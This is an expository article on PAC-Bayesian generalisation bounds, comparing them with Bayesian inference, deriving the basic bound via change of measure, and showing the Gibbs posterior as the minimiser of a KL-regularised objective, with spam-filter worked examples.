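# PAC-Bayesian bounds, Bayesian inference and KL-regularised objectives

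## What PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayes' rule each say

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on the average error a predictor will make on new cases. The limit depends on the predictor's error on the cases already seen, and on how much a probability distribution chosen after seeing the data differs from one fixed beforehand. Researchers call these distributions the posterior and the prior. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. They have different meanings in the two theories, although under certain conditions the posterior with the smallest limit is exactly the Bayesian one.

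Both theories address how much to trust each of many candidate predictors, given n labelled examples. Suppose the examples are 1,000 e-mails marked as spam or not spam, and the candidates are spam filters. A filter that made 50 mistakes on these e-mails has an observed error rate of 5%, but its true error rate, the rate on future mail, may be higher. It is easy to bound how much higher for a single filter picked before anyone looked at the e-mails. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the observed one. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 3.9 percentage points.

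The calculation fails for a filter that someone picked because it did well. Yevgeny Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an extreme example. There are 2n possible inputs, with labels assigned at random, and one predictor for every possible labelling. For any sample of n examples, some predictor fits perfectly. But the sample leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and on those the predictor does no better than a coin toss, so its expected error is at least 25%. A safe margin has to cover every candidate at once. For M candidates, Alquier shows that √(ln(M/δ)/2n) is enough, which comes to 9.2 percentage points for a million filters. This formula treats all candidates alike, and it gives no finite margin when there are infinitely many, as with a neural network with real-valued weights. Bayesian and PAC-Bayesian methods both weight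 all the candidates instead of choosing one.

### Risk, randomised predictors and the KL divergence

Let θ denote a predictor, or the parameters that specify one. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk R(θ) is the expected loss of θ on a new example, and the empirical risk r(θ) is its mean loss on the n examples in the sample. R(θ) is fixed but unknown, while r(θ) is known but depends on the sample.

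The prior π is a distribution over predictors that is fixed before the data are seen, and the posterior ρ is one chosen afterwards. A posterior defines a randomised predictor, also called a Gibbs predictor, which draws a fresh θ from ρ for every prediction. If ρ puts weight 0.9 on filter A and 0.1 on filter B, then A handles about nine e-mails in ten and B handles the rest. R(ρ) and r(ρ) denote the averages of R(θ) and r(θ) under ρ, so R(ρ) is the expected loss of the randomised predictor. This can differ from the loss of a committee in which the filters vote.

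The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) when θ comes from ρ. For two predictors, with posterior weights q and 1 − q and prior weights p and 1 − p, it is

KL(ρ‖π) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With a prior of 0.5 on each of two predictors and a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms of the KL divergence are 0.529 and −0.161, which sum to 0.368. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.511, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A posterior that puts all its weight on one predictor has a divergence of ln(1/π(θ)), which here is ln 2, or 0.693.

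For continuous parameters, Alquier (2025), in the lecture *PAC-Bayes bounds*, explains the KL divergence in terms of volume. If the prior is uniform over a region and the posterior is uniform over a smaller region inside it, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger volume to the smaller. Shrinking a ball of radius C to one of radius ε in d dimensions therefore gives a divergence of d ln(C/ε). If the posterior puts weight where the prior put none, the divergence is infinite. Seldin interprets the KL divergence as the amount of selection made using the sample, and compares it to a restaurant where guests pay on the way out for the dishes they took. Older theory penalises the size of the whole class of predictors, like a buffet with a fixed price at the door.

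### The rule and the bound

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, p(data | θ), which is the probability that θ gives to the observed data. The rule is

p(θ | data) = π(θ) p(data | θ) / Z,

where Z, the marginal likelihood, is the average of p(data | θ) over the prior. In words, each predictor's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

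To apply the rule to the two filters, suppose each assigns probability 3/4 to the label it predicts. The filters predict different labels for two e-mails, and A is right both times. A assigned the two correct labels a joint probability of 9/16, and B assigned them 1/16. With equal priors, Z is 5/16, and the Bayesian posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

Alquier begins with a PAC-Bayes bound that goes back to the statistician Olivier Catoni. Let the loss lie between 0 and C, let the examples be independent draws from one distribution, and fix the prior π and a number λ > 0 before seeing them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

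R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λC²/(8n).

The expected loss of the randomised predictor on new data is thus at most its mean loss on the sample, plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of its distribution from the prior, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The weight λ sets how much the sample loss counts relative to the penalty.

Suppose A made 50 mistakes on the 1,000 e-mails and B made 250. Under the likelihood above, the data favour A by a factor of 3 to the power 200, so the Bayesian posterior puts almost all its weight on A. The posterior's KL divergence from a prior that weights A and B equally is 0.693. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 200, the bound limits the error rate on future mail to 5% + 1.8% + 2.5%, or 9.3%.

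### Origin and aim

PAC-Bayes bounds combine PAC guarantees with Bayesian methods. Guedj's *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) traces "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct", to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. The term now covers any limit on risk that holds with a probability as close to one as the user likes. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (July 1997) brought this kind of guarantee to a Bayesian method. Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* describe that paper as the first formal link between the marginal likelihood and performance on new data. Its bound used the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of predictors consistent with the sample.

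David McAllester then proved the first PAC-Bayesian theorems proper, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999). In the journal version of the 1998 paper, McAllester (1999) explains that he wanted to let users put knowledge about the expected setting into a prior and still have a guarantee in every setting where the examples are independent draws from one distribution. He also had a practical reason to want this guarantee. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) cites 1995 experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which Bayesian and related algorithms tended to overfit (fit accidents of the sample) when the Bayesian assumptions failed.

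### Where the two theories differ

In Bayesian statistics, the prior describes how plausible each θ is before the data are seen. In a PAC-Bayes bound, it need not describe plausibility. Seldin calls it an auxiliary construction and explains it in the simpler case of a countable list of predictors. The user accepts a total probability δ that the guarantee fails, and the prior divides δ among the predictors, giving each the share π(θ)δ. A predictor with a larger share gets a tighter bound, but the values of π(θ) cannot sum to more than one, so giving more to some predictors leaves less for others. In Seldin's example, a prior over decision trees gives half of δ to trees of depth 0, a quarter to depth 1, an eighth to depth 2 and so on, and divides each portion equally among the trees of that depth. The equal division is based on symmetry, and one can use this prior without believing that shallow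 trees are more often true. Guedj adds that a prior may favour predictors simply because they are sparse or quick to compute.

Sources differ on how to describe the PAC-Bayesian prior. Course notes from the University of Washington describe it as subjective belief about which hypotheses are true. McAllester takes a middle position. He says users should give high prior probability to predictors they expect to fit well, and the prior resembles a Bayesian one in this sense, but the inequality holds even if that guess is poor. This description seems the best, because beliefs are a reasonable source of a PAC-Bayesian prior but the theorem does not depend on where the prior came from.

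The word "posterior" is used even more loosely in PAC-Bayes. Bayes' rule gives a single posterior for a given prior, likelihood and data, but in PAC-Bayes any distribution over predictors qualifies. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) stress in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that it may differ from the Bayesian posterior for the same prior. Because the bound covers all posteriors at once, the user can look at the data, try many distributions and keep the best, and the guarantee still holds. Seldin notes that the Bayesian posterior is typically not the one that minimises the bound. One reason is that the minimiser depends on the loss function. A Bayesian who decides that losing a genuine message is worse than letting spam through keeps the same posterior and acts on it differently. In PAC-Bayes, the same decision changes r, and therefore which posterior minimises the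 bound. The two posteriors can coincide when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

A Bayesian has to supply a likelihood, and on the usual reading one of the candidate θ generated the observed data. Guedj considers it a fair criticism of Bayesian learning that its performance depends heavily on this modelling. A PAC-Bayesian needs no model of how the data arose. The predictors may be rules that output "spam" or "not spam" without a probability, and the distribution that generated the e-mails may be unlike anything in the candidate set. But the theorem has its own conditions, and Rivasplata and colleagues list the usual ones as a prior that does not depend on the data, a bounded loss, and independent draws from a common distribution. They show that all three serve to control one term in the proof. None of these conditions is trivial. For example, if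 spammers change their methods next month, future mail will no longer come from the distribution that generated the sample, and the 9.3% limit will not apply to it.

The two probabilities also refer to different things. The Bayesian 0.9 is a probability about θ with the two e-mails held fixed. The 0.95 in the PAC-Bayes example is a probability about samples. If people drew many sets of 1,000 e-mails, the inequality would fail for some posterior in at most one set in twenty. The 0.95 is not the probability that A is the better filter, and for the one sample in hand the inequality either holds or does not. Frequentist statistics treats probability as a frequency over repeated samples, so Seldin classes PAC-Bayes as a frequentist framework despite its name. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) likewise observed that researchers had mostly used it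 as one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes it as a bridge because optimising a frequentist bound produces distributions much like Bayesian posteriors, and that description is accurate too.

### What a poor prior does

The difference matters in practice when the prior is wrong. In the example of the two e-mails, a Bayesian who starts from equal priors reports a probability of 0.9 for A. But if A is the true model in only one in a hundred situations of this kind, the prior should be 1/100 and the correct posterior is 1/12. The Bayesian's arithmetic was right, but the error in the prior carried over to the posterior. More data would correct this, but you can't tell from the 0.9 alone that it needs correcting.

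A PAC-Bayes bound remains true with a bad prior, but it is looser. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) states that "every valid prior yields a valid bound", where a valid prior is one fixed without looking at the data that the bound uses. The table uses the 1,000 e-mails again, with all the posterior weight on A and the same δ and λ as before.

| Prior probability of filter A | KL(ρ‖π) | Upper limit on the future error rate |
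|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 9.3% |
| 1/100 | 4.61 | 11.3% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.82 | 15.9% |
| 0 | infinite | none |

A prior with odds of a million to one against the better filter raises the bound by less than seven percentage points, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the odds. That penalty is mild with two candidates, but it may not be for a neural network with millions of weights, because the posterior can move slightly away from the prior in very many directions and the penalties add up. The KL term then often dominates the bound, and *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* concludes that the prior must essentially predict the posterior to keep the term small. In such cases, Rivasplata and colleagues call a prior fixed without data "a wild guess". An upper bound of 100% on an error rate is valid but uninformative, and is usually called vacuous.

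## How the KL divergence enters a PAC-Bayes bound

The 9.3% limit for the spam filters came from a theorem that covers every posterior at once. The proof bounds a single number that depends on the prior and the sample but not on the posterior, because even two filters allow infinitely many posteriors, too many to check one by one. The change-of-measure inequality then turns the bound on that number into a limit for any posterior. This step adds a KL divergence term, which loosens the limit. The rest of the proof uses two standard results, Markov's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma. The version below follows Alquier and assumes losses between 0 and 1.

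### Change of measure

Let E_π[h] be the average of a function h(θ) when θ comes from the prior, and E_ρ[h] its average when θ comes from the posterior. For every bounded h and every ρ,

E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^h].

Solomon Kullback stated this in 1959 for finitely many predictors. The general version is usually named after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, who published it in 1975. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, also credit Imre Csiszár, who published a proof the same year.

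The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves the inequality in a few lines, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. That fact follows from ln x ≤ x − 1. The average of ln(π/ρ) under ρ is −KL(ρ‖π), and it is at most the average of π/ρ − 1, which cannot exceed zero. Now define a tilted version of the prior, with more weight where h is large:

π_h(θ) = π(θ) e^{h(θ)} / E_π[e^h].

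Taking the logarithm of ρ/π_h and averaging it under ρ gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[h] + ln E_π[e^h].

The left side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when ρ is π_h, and this condition is also used to find the posterior that minimises the bound.

Suppose h is 2 for filter A and 0 for filter B, with prior weights of 0.5 each and posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The posterior average of h is 1.8. The KL divergence is 0.368 and the logarithm of the prior average of e^h is 1.434. Their sum is 1.802. The inequality is nearly an equality because the tilted prior gives A a weight of 0.88, close to the posterior's 0.9.

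### Markov's inequality and the fixed prior

To apply this to prediction, let h(θ) be λ[R(θ) − r(θ)], which is λ times the amount by which a predictor's risk exceeds its empirical risk. Change of measure then gives, for every ρ,

λ[R(ρ) − r(ρ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln W, where W = E_π[e^{λ(R(θ) − r(θ))}].

We cannot compute W because R is unknown, but each sample gives a single non-negative value of W, whatever the posterior. Markov's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, W is at most E_S[W]/δ, where E_S is the average over samples. If W exceeded this value with probability greater than δ, those samples alone would make its mean greater than E_S[W]. On any sample where the inequality holds, the resulting bound applies to every posterior.

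It remains to find a limit for E_S[W], an average over samples of an average over predictors. If the prior does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places (mathematicians call this Fubini's theorem):

E_S E_π[e^{λ(R(θ) − r(θ))}] = E_π E_S[e^{λ(R(θ) − r(θ))}].

On the right, θ stays fixed while the sample varies, so the problem reduces to a single predictor chosen independently of the sample. Chugg and colleagues note that this exchange requires a data-free prior. A prior that depended on the sample could give extra weight to the predictors whose empirical risk is too low on that sample.

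Seldin's example with random labels shows how large the error can be. Suppose someone finds a predictor that memorises the labels of 1,000 examples, and then puts all the prior weight on it. If the posterior is the same distribution, the KL divergence is zero. With λ = 200 and δ = 0.05, the formula would give a limit of 0 + 1.5% + 2.5% = 4% for a predictor whose expected error is at least 25%.

The order of choices matters for the other quantities too. The user must fix π, δ, n and λ first, then draw the sample, and only then choose ρ. The weight λ belongs on this list because it appears in W. The sample size n belongs there because someone who collects e-mails until the limit looks good enough has used the data to choose n. Chugg and colleagues remove the restriction on n by replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality, which controls a whole sequence of values as data arrive. For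 losses between 0 and 1, their limit holds at every sample size t simultaneously, with a penalty of

[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(λt/n) + λ/(8n).

Here n is a sample size planned in advance. When t equals n, the penalty is the same as in the ordinary bound, despite the extra protection.

### Hoeffding's lemma and the finished bound

For a fixed predictor, r(θ) is the mean of n independent losses, so its exponential average is a product of n equal factors. If ℓ is the loss on one example,

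E_S[e^{λ(R(θ) − r(θ))}] = (E[e^{(λ/n)(R(θ) − ℓ)}])ⁿ.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by e^{λ²/(8n²)}. The 8 arises because a quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4 and, by the lemma, its exponential average is no larger than that of a normal variable with variance 1/4. Multiplying the n factors gives a bound of e^{λ²/(8n)}. This bound is the same for every θ, so averaging over the prior does not change it, and E_S[W] is at most e^{λ²/(8n)}.

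Putting the parts together and dividing by λ gives the earlier bound with C = 1, for every ρ and with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n).

The KL divergence comes from the change of measure, ln(1/δ) from Markov's inequality, and λ/(8n) from Hoeffding's lemma. A larger λ shrinks the KL and confidence terms but enlarges the Hoeffding term, so choosing λ is a separate problem. The proof also shows why Rivasplata and colleagues could trace the usual three conditions to the single term W. A data-free prior allows the order of the averages to be swapped, independent draws allow the exponential average to be split into factors, and a bounded loss limits each factor.

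Repeating the argument with r − R in place of R − r gives a lower bound on R(ρ). Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026), in *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, combine the two bounds to bound |R(ρ) − r(ρ)|, which only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). Alquier also bounds the average of R(ρ) over samples, and that bound has no ln(1/δ) term.

Another version of the bound applies when a user draws one predictor from the posterior and uses it for every prediction, instead of drawing a new one each time. The term ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) replaces the KL divergence, and the probability 1 − δ is over both the sample and the draw. With the posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this term is 0.59 if the user draws A and −1.61 if the user draws B, which is negative because the posterior gives B less weight than the prior does. The average of the two values under the posterior is the KL divergence, 0.368.

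### The price of choosing after seeing the data

In Seldin's restaurant comparison, the KL term corresponds to the bill for making a selection after seeing the data. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, connects PAC-Bayes to ordinary statistics by describing it as a continuous version of the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities.

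For one predictor fixed in advance, Markov's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma alone give

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

Replacing δ with each predictor's share, π(θ)δ, extends this to a countable list. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor on the list satisfies

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + [ln(1/π(θ)) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n).

The PAC-Bayes bound gives the same formula when the posterior puts all its weight on θ, because the KL divergence is then ln(1/π(θ)). If the prior gives M predictors equal weight, the divergence is ln M. The best λ is then √(8n ln(M/δ)), and the whole penalty becomes √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), the margin given earlier for M candidates.

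Change of measure improves on the union bound when several predictors are about equally good. Van Erven calls the union bound "quite crude" in that situation. Suppose there are a million filters with equal prior weights, and 10,000 of them each make about 50 mistakes on the 1,000 e-mails. A posterior that puts all its weight on one of these 10,000 has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. A posterior spread evenly over all 10,000 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, and about the same empirical risk. With λ = 200, the KL term falls from 6.9 percentage points to 2.3. It is smaller because spreading the posterior is a less specific choice, which leaves less opportunity to be misled by chance.

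With continuous parameters, spreading the posterior is a necessity. A posterior concentrated on one point has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so the union bound has no direct equivalent. Alquier works out the case of normal distributions. If the prior has mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and the posterior has centre m and standard deviation s, then

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)[s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1].

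The term with ‖m‖² grows as the posterior's centre moves away from the prior's, and the other terms grow as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. A wider posterior makes these other terms smaller but includes worse predictors. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the spread adds at most Ls√d to the empirical risk. Alquier's choice of s = σ/√n makes this addition small for large n and keeps the sum of the other terms below (d/2) ln n. With 1,000 examples, that is at most about 3.5 for each parameter, or 1.7 percentage points in the bound when λ is 200. This is tolerable for a model with two or three parameters, but not for one with hundreds.

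### An example with two predictors

*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with two predictors and a sample of 500 data points. One predictor makes no mistakes on the sample and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a weight of 1/2, δ is 0.05 and λ is 100.

The posterior that minimises the bound gives the worse predictor a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰, which is negligible. Its empirical risk is therefore practically zero, and its KL divergence from the prior is ln 2, or 0.693. The penalty has three parts:

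- the KL term, 0.693/100 = 0.007
- the confidence term, ln(20)/100 = 0.030
- the Hoeffding term, 100/(8 × 500) = 0.025

They add to 0.062, so the limit on future errors is 6.2%. Choosing between the two predictors accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of this. The other 5.5 points would apply even to a single predictor fixed in advance.

For contrast, Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a prior with all its weight on one predictor whose empirical risk is 0.1. This is better than the two-predictor prior's average empirical risk of 0.25, but the limit is worse, at 0.1 + 0.030 + 0.025, or 15.5%. The posterior must equal the prior, because any other choice would make the KL divergence infinite. A prior can contain many bad predictors and still lead to a good bound, provided it gives enough weight to good ones. If the prior weight of the perfect predictor is p, the KL term is ln(1/p)/100,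 and the limit reaches 15.5% only when p falls to e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove this point more generally. For a large class of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over values of the empirical risk, and not otherwise on the structure of the set of predictors. They conclude that these bounds, though still valid as guarantees, cannot fully explain why a learning method works on new data, since much of the explanation must already lie in the prior.

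### Other forms of the bound

The basic bound is easy to prove and to minimise, but it is often not the tightest available. Alquier presents several alternatives for the 0-1 loss, along with a theorem that Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand proved in 2009, which shows how they are related. The theorem replaces λ(R − r) in the proof with nD(r, R), where D is any convex function of the empirical and true risks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

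D(r(ρ), R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_S E_π[e^{nD(r(θ), R(θ))}]]/n.

Because D is convex, its value at the average risks is no larger than its average over predictors. Each choice of D measures the gap between r and R differently.

**McAllester's square-root form** corresponds to a squared gap. Chugg and colleagues state it as

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)]/(2(n − 1))).

This bound contains no λ, so the user does not have to guess a good value before seeing the data, but it has an additional ln n under the square root. The square root also makes the right side harder to minimise over ρ, because change of measure no longer gives the minimiser directly.

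**The Langford–Seeger form** uses the KL divergence between two coins, one with probability r(ρ) of landing heads and the other with probability R(ρ). With kl for this two-outcome divergence and the constants of Andreas Maurer, who tightened the original, it is

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The limit on R(ρ) is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. By Pinsker's inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ 2(R − r)², so this form implies a square-root bound. The kl form improves on that bound most when the empirical risk is near zero. In that case kl(0‖R) equals −ln(1 − R), which is roughly R, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin give an approximation for the cases in between, R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(2r(ρ)B) + 2B, where B is the right side of the kl inequality. Alquier considers the 1/n rate very important for neural networks, which often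 classify their training data perfectly.

**Catoni's form**, from a 2007 monograph, keeps λ but avoids the slack in Hoeffding's lemma:

R(ρ) ≤ (1 − exp{−λr(ρ)/n − [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n}) / (1 − e^{−λ/n}).

For the 0-1 loss, the function D behind this formula has an exponential average of exactly 1, so the term bounded by Hoeffding's lemma disappears. The gain is easier to see in a slightly looser version, which multiplies r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ by (λ/n)/(1 − e^{−λ/n}). When λ/n is 0.2, this factor is 1.10, whereas the basic bound adds 2.5 percentage points however small the other terms are. For a fixed λ, the same posterior minimises both bounds.

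The table shows all four forms applied to the two-predictor example and to the spam filters. Both columns use δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of ln 2, and the forms that contain λ use λ/n = 0.2.

| Form of the bound | Two predictors (n = 500, empirical risk 0) | Spam filters (n = 1,000, empirical risk 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| McAllester | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Langford–Seeger | 1.5% | 8.2% |
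| Catoni | 4.1% | 7.5% |

McAllester's form comes last in both columns because λ = 0.2n happens to be a good choice for the basic bound in these examples. With a badly chosen λ, the order can reverse. At λ = n, the Hoeffding term alone is 12.5 percentage points, and the basic limit for the two predictors rises to 13.2%. The same change lowers the limit from Catoni's form from 4.1% to 1.2%. A user who fixed λ = n because they expected almost no errors would therefore have got a lower limit from Catoni's form than from the Langford–Seeger form.

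According to Alquier, no choice of D seems to give a smaller bound in expectation than the Langford–Seeger form, ignoring its ln(2√n) term. That term explains the right-hand column of the table. With 1,000 examples it is 4.1, several times the KL divergence of 0.69. It hardly matters when the KL divergence is in the thousands, as it can be for a neural network.

### Losses without an upper limit

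Many common losses have no maximum. The squared error of a prediction can be arbitrarily large, and so can the log loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Change of measure and Markov's inequality still work for such losses, but Hoeffding's lemma does not. Germain and colleagues therefore start from the bound as it stands before the lemma comes in:

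R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/λ, where Ψ = ln E_π E_S[e^{λ(R(θ) − r(θ))}].

Ψ depends on the unknown data distribution, so the user needs an assumption about large losses to bound it. Diaby and colleagues assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning its exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal variable with some standard deviation σ. The Hoeffding term then becomes λσ²/(2n). A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, which gives λ/(8n) again.

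Squared error can violate even this condition, so Germain and colleagues use a weaker one, called sub-gamma. It has a variance factor s² and a scale c, and requires the exponential averages to be bounded only for λ below n/c. The Hoeffding term then becomes λs²/(2n(1 − cλ/n)). They derive s² and c for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, noise and prior. The smallest valid s² grows with the number of inputs and with the size of the true coefficients, which the user is trying to learn.

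The resulting penalty can be large. For example, with ten inputs of variance 1, a prior variance of 0.1, a true coefficient vector of squared length 1, and noise of variance 0.25, the penalty is 2.75 at λ = n. The best possible predictor has an expected squared error of 0.25, so a bound with this penalty is valid under its assumptions but far too loose to certify a good predictor.

Another approach is to restrict or discount predictors that can have very large losses. Germain and colleagues mention giving zero prior weight to any θ whose log loss can leave a chosen interval, after which the ordinary bound applies. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses a less drastic condition, in which each predictor's losses have a finite range C(θ), though no single range covers all predictors. Hoeffding's lemma then applies to each predictor separately, and Ψ is at most ln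 E_π[e^{λ²C(θ)²/(8n)}]. For this expression to be finite, the prior weight has to fall quickly as C(θ) grows.

Some losses have such heavy tails that the average of their exponential is infinite. For these, researchers assume only that certain moments are finite, such as the second moment, which is the average squared loss. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) lists bounds by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári and by Haddouche and Guedj that need only a finite second moment.

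Alquier and Guedj proved bounds that can work with other moments, but *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that these bounds measure the distance between posterior and prior with divergences other than KL, and that their confidence penalty grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, 1/δ is 20 and ln(1/δ) is 3. At δ = 0.001, they are 1,000 and 6.9, so high confidence carries a much larger penalty when losses are heavy-tailed.

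## The Gibbs posterior as the distribution that minimises the bound

Because a PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior at once, the user can search for the posterior with the lowest limit. In the basic bound,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n),

the terms ln(1/δ)/λ and λ/(8n) do not change with ρ once the user has fixed λ, n and δ. Minimising the limit therefore means minimising r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ or, after multiplication by λ,

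λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π).

This is a KL-regularised objective. The first term is small for posteriors that fit the sample, and the second is small for posteriors close to the prior. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. At λ = 200, increasing the KL divergence by one unit improves the objective only if the empirical risk falls by more than half a percentage point. Neither δ nor the Hoeffding term appears in the objective, so people can train with it without knowing the bound.

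### The variational identity

The minimiser has an explicit formula. The Gibbs posterior, ρ_λ, multiplies each predictor's prior weight by e^{−λr(θ)} and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

ρ_λ(θ) = π(θ) e^{−λr(θ)} / Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_π[e^{−λr(θ)}].

The normalising constant Z_λ is large when the prior gives much of its weight to predictors that fit the sample well. Z_λ is the marginal likelihood when the loss is log loss and λ = n.

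The Gibbs posterior is the tilted prior from the proof of change of measure, with h = −λr. Putting this h into the identity used in that proof and rearranging gives

λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) − ln Z_λ.

The objective is on the left. On the right, only KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) depends on ρ, since ln Z_λ is determined by the prior, the sample and λ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when ρ equals ρ_λ, so the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser and the minimum is −ln Z_λ. Any other posterior raises the objective by exactly its KL divergence from ρ_λ, and raises the bound on future risk by that amount divided by λ.

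Suppose filter A made 50 mistakes on the 1,000 e-mails and a new filter, C, made 60. With λ = 200, λr is 10 for A and 12 for C. Equal prior weights give Z_λ = (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²)/2, so −ln Z_λ is 10.566. The last column of the table uses δ = 0.05.

| Posterior weights on A and C | λr(ρ) | KL(ρ‖π) | Sum | Limit on future errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the prior) | 11.000 | 0 | 11.000 | 9.50% |
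| 0.88 and 0.12 (the Gibbs posterior) | 10.238 | 0.328 | 10.566 | 9.28% |
| 1 and 0 (A alone) | 10.000 | 0.693 | 10.693 | 9.34% |

Using A alone gives the best fit but a slightly worse bound than the mixture. A difference of ten mistakes in a thousand is weak evidence for preferring one filter to the other, and at this λ the improvement in fit is smaller than the increase in the KL term.

The same distribution minimises Catoni's form of the bound. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, prove this by noting that the bound is an increasing function of r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ. They also use the minimum, −ln Z_λ, to assess whether extra features available only in training could help learning, such as biopsy results for a system that will later see only scans. They compute ln Z_λ with and without the features,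 and the setting with the larger value has the smaller bound. The change in ln Z_λ from adding the features equals λ times the improvement in fit, minus the increase in KL divergence. They note that a smaller bound does not guarantee a lower true risk.

Some training objectives have no minimiser. For example, if a straight line separates two classes perfectly, logistic regression can always lower its loss by making its weights larger, so no finite weights are best. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* that, with the KL term added, the problem always has exactly one solution when the reference distribution is a probability distribution, even if the unregularised problem has none.

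The solution depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the penalty is reversed to KL(π‖ρ), a case Perlaza and colleagues also describe, the solution has weights π(θ)/[λ(β + r(θ))], with β chosen so that they sum to one. These weights fall much more slowly than the Gibbs weights as the loss grows. Filter B, which makes 250 mistakes, has a weight relative to A of about e⁻⁴⁰ in the Gibbs posterior, but 1.2% under the reversed penalty.

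The formula also relies on λ being fixed in advance. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) analyses a PAC-Bayes rule that uses a nonlinear function of the empirical risk. The minimiser is still the prior times an exponential of the errors, but the weight in the exponent depends on the error rate of the resulting posterior. Only one weight is consistent with the error rate of the posterior it produces, and the data determine that weight.

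### From the prior to the best-fitting predictors

The ratio of two predictors' weights shows what λ does:

ρ_λ(A)/ρ_λ(C) = [π(A)/π(C)] × e^{λ[r(C) − r(A)]}.

Each additional mistake on the sample multiplies a filter's relative weight by e^{−λ/n}. With n = 1,000 and λ = 200, that factor is 0.82.

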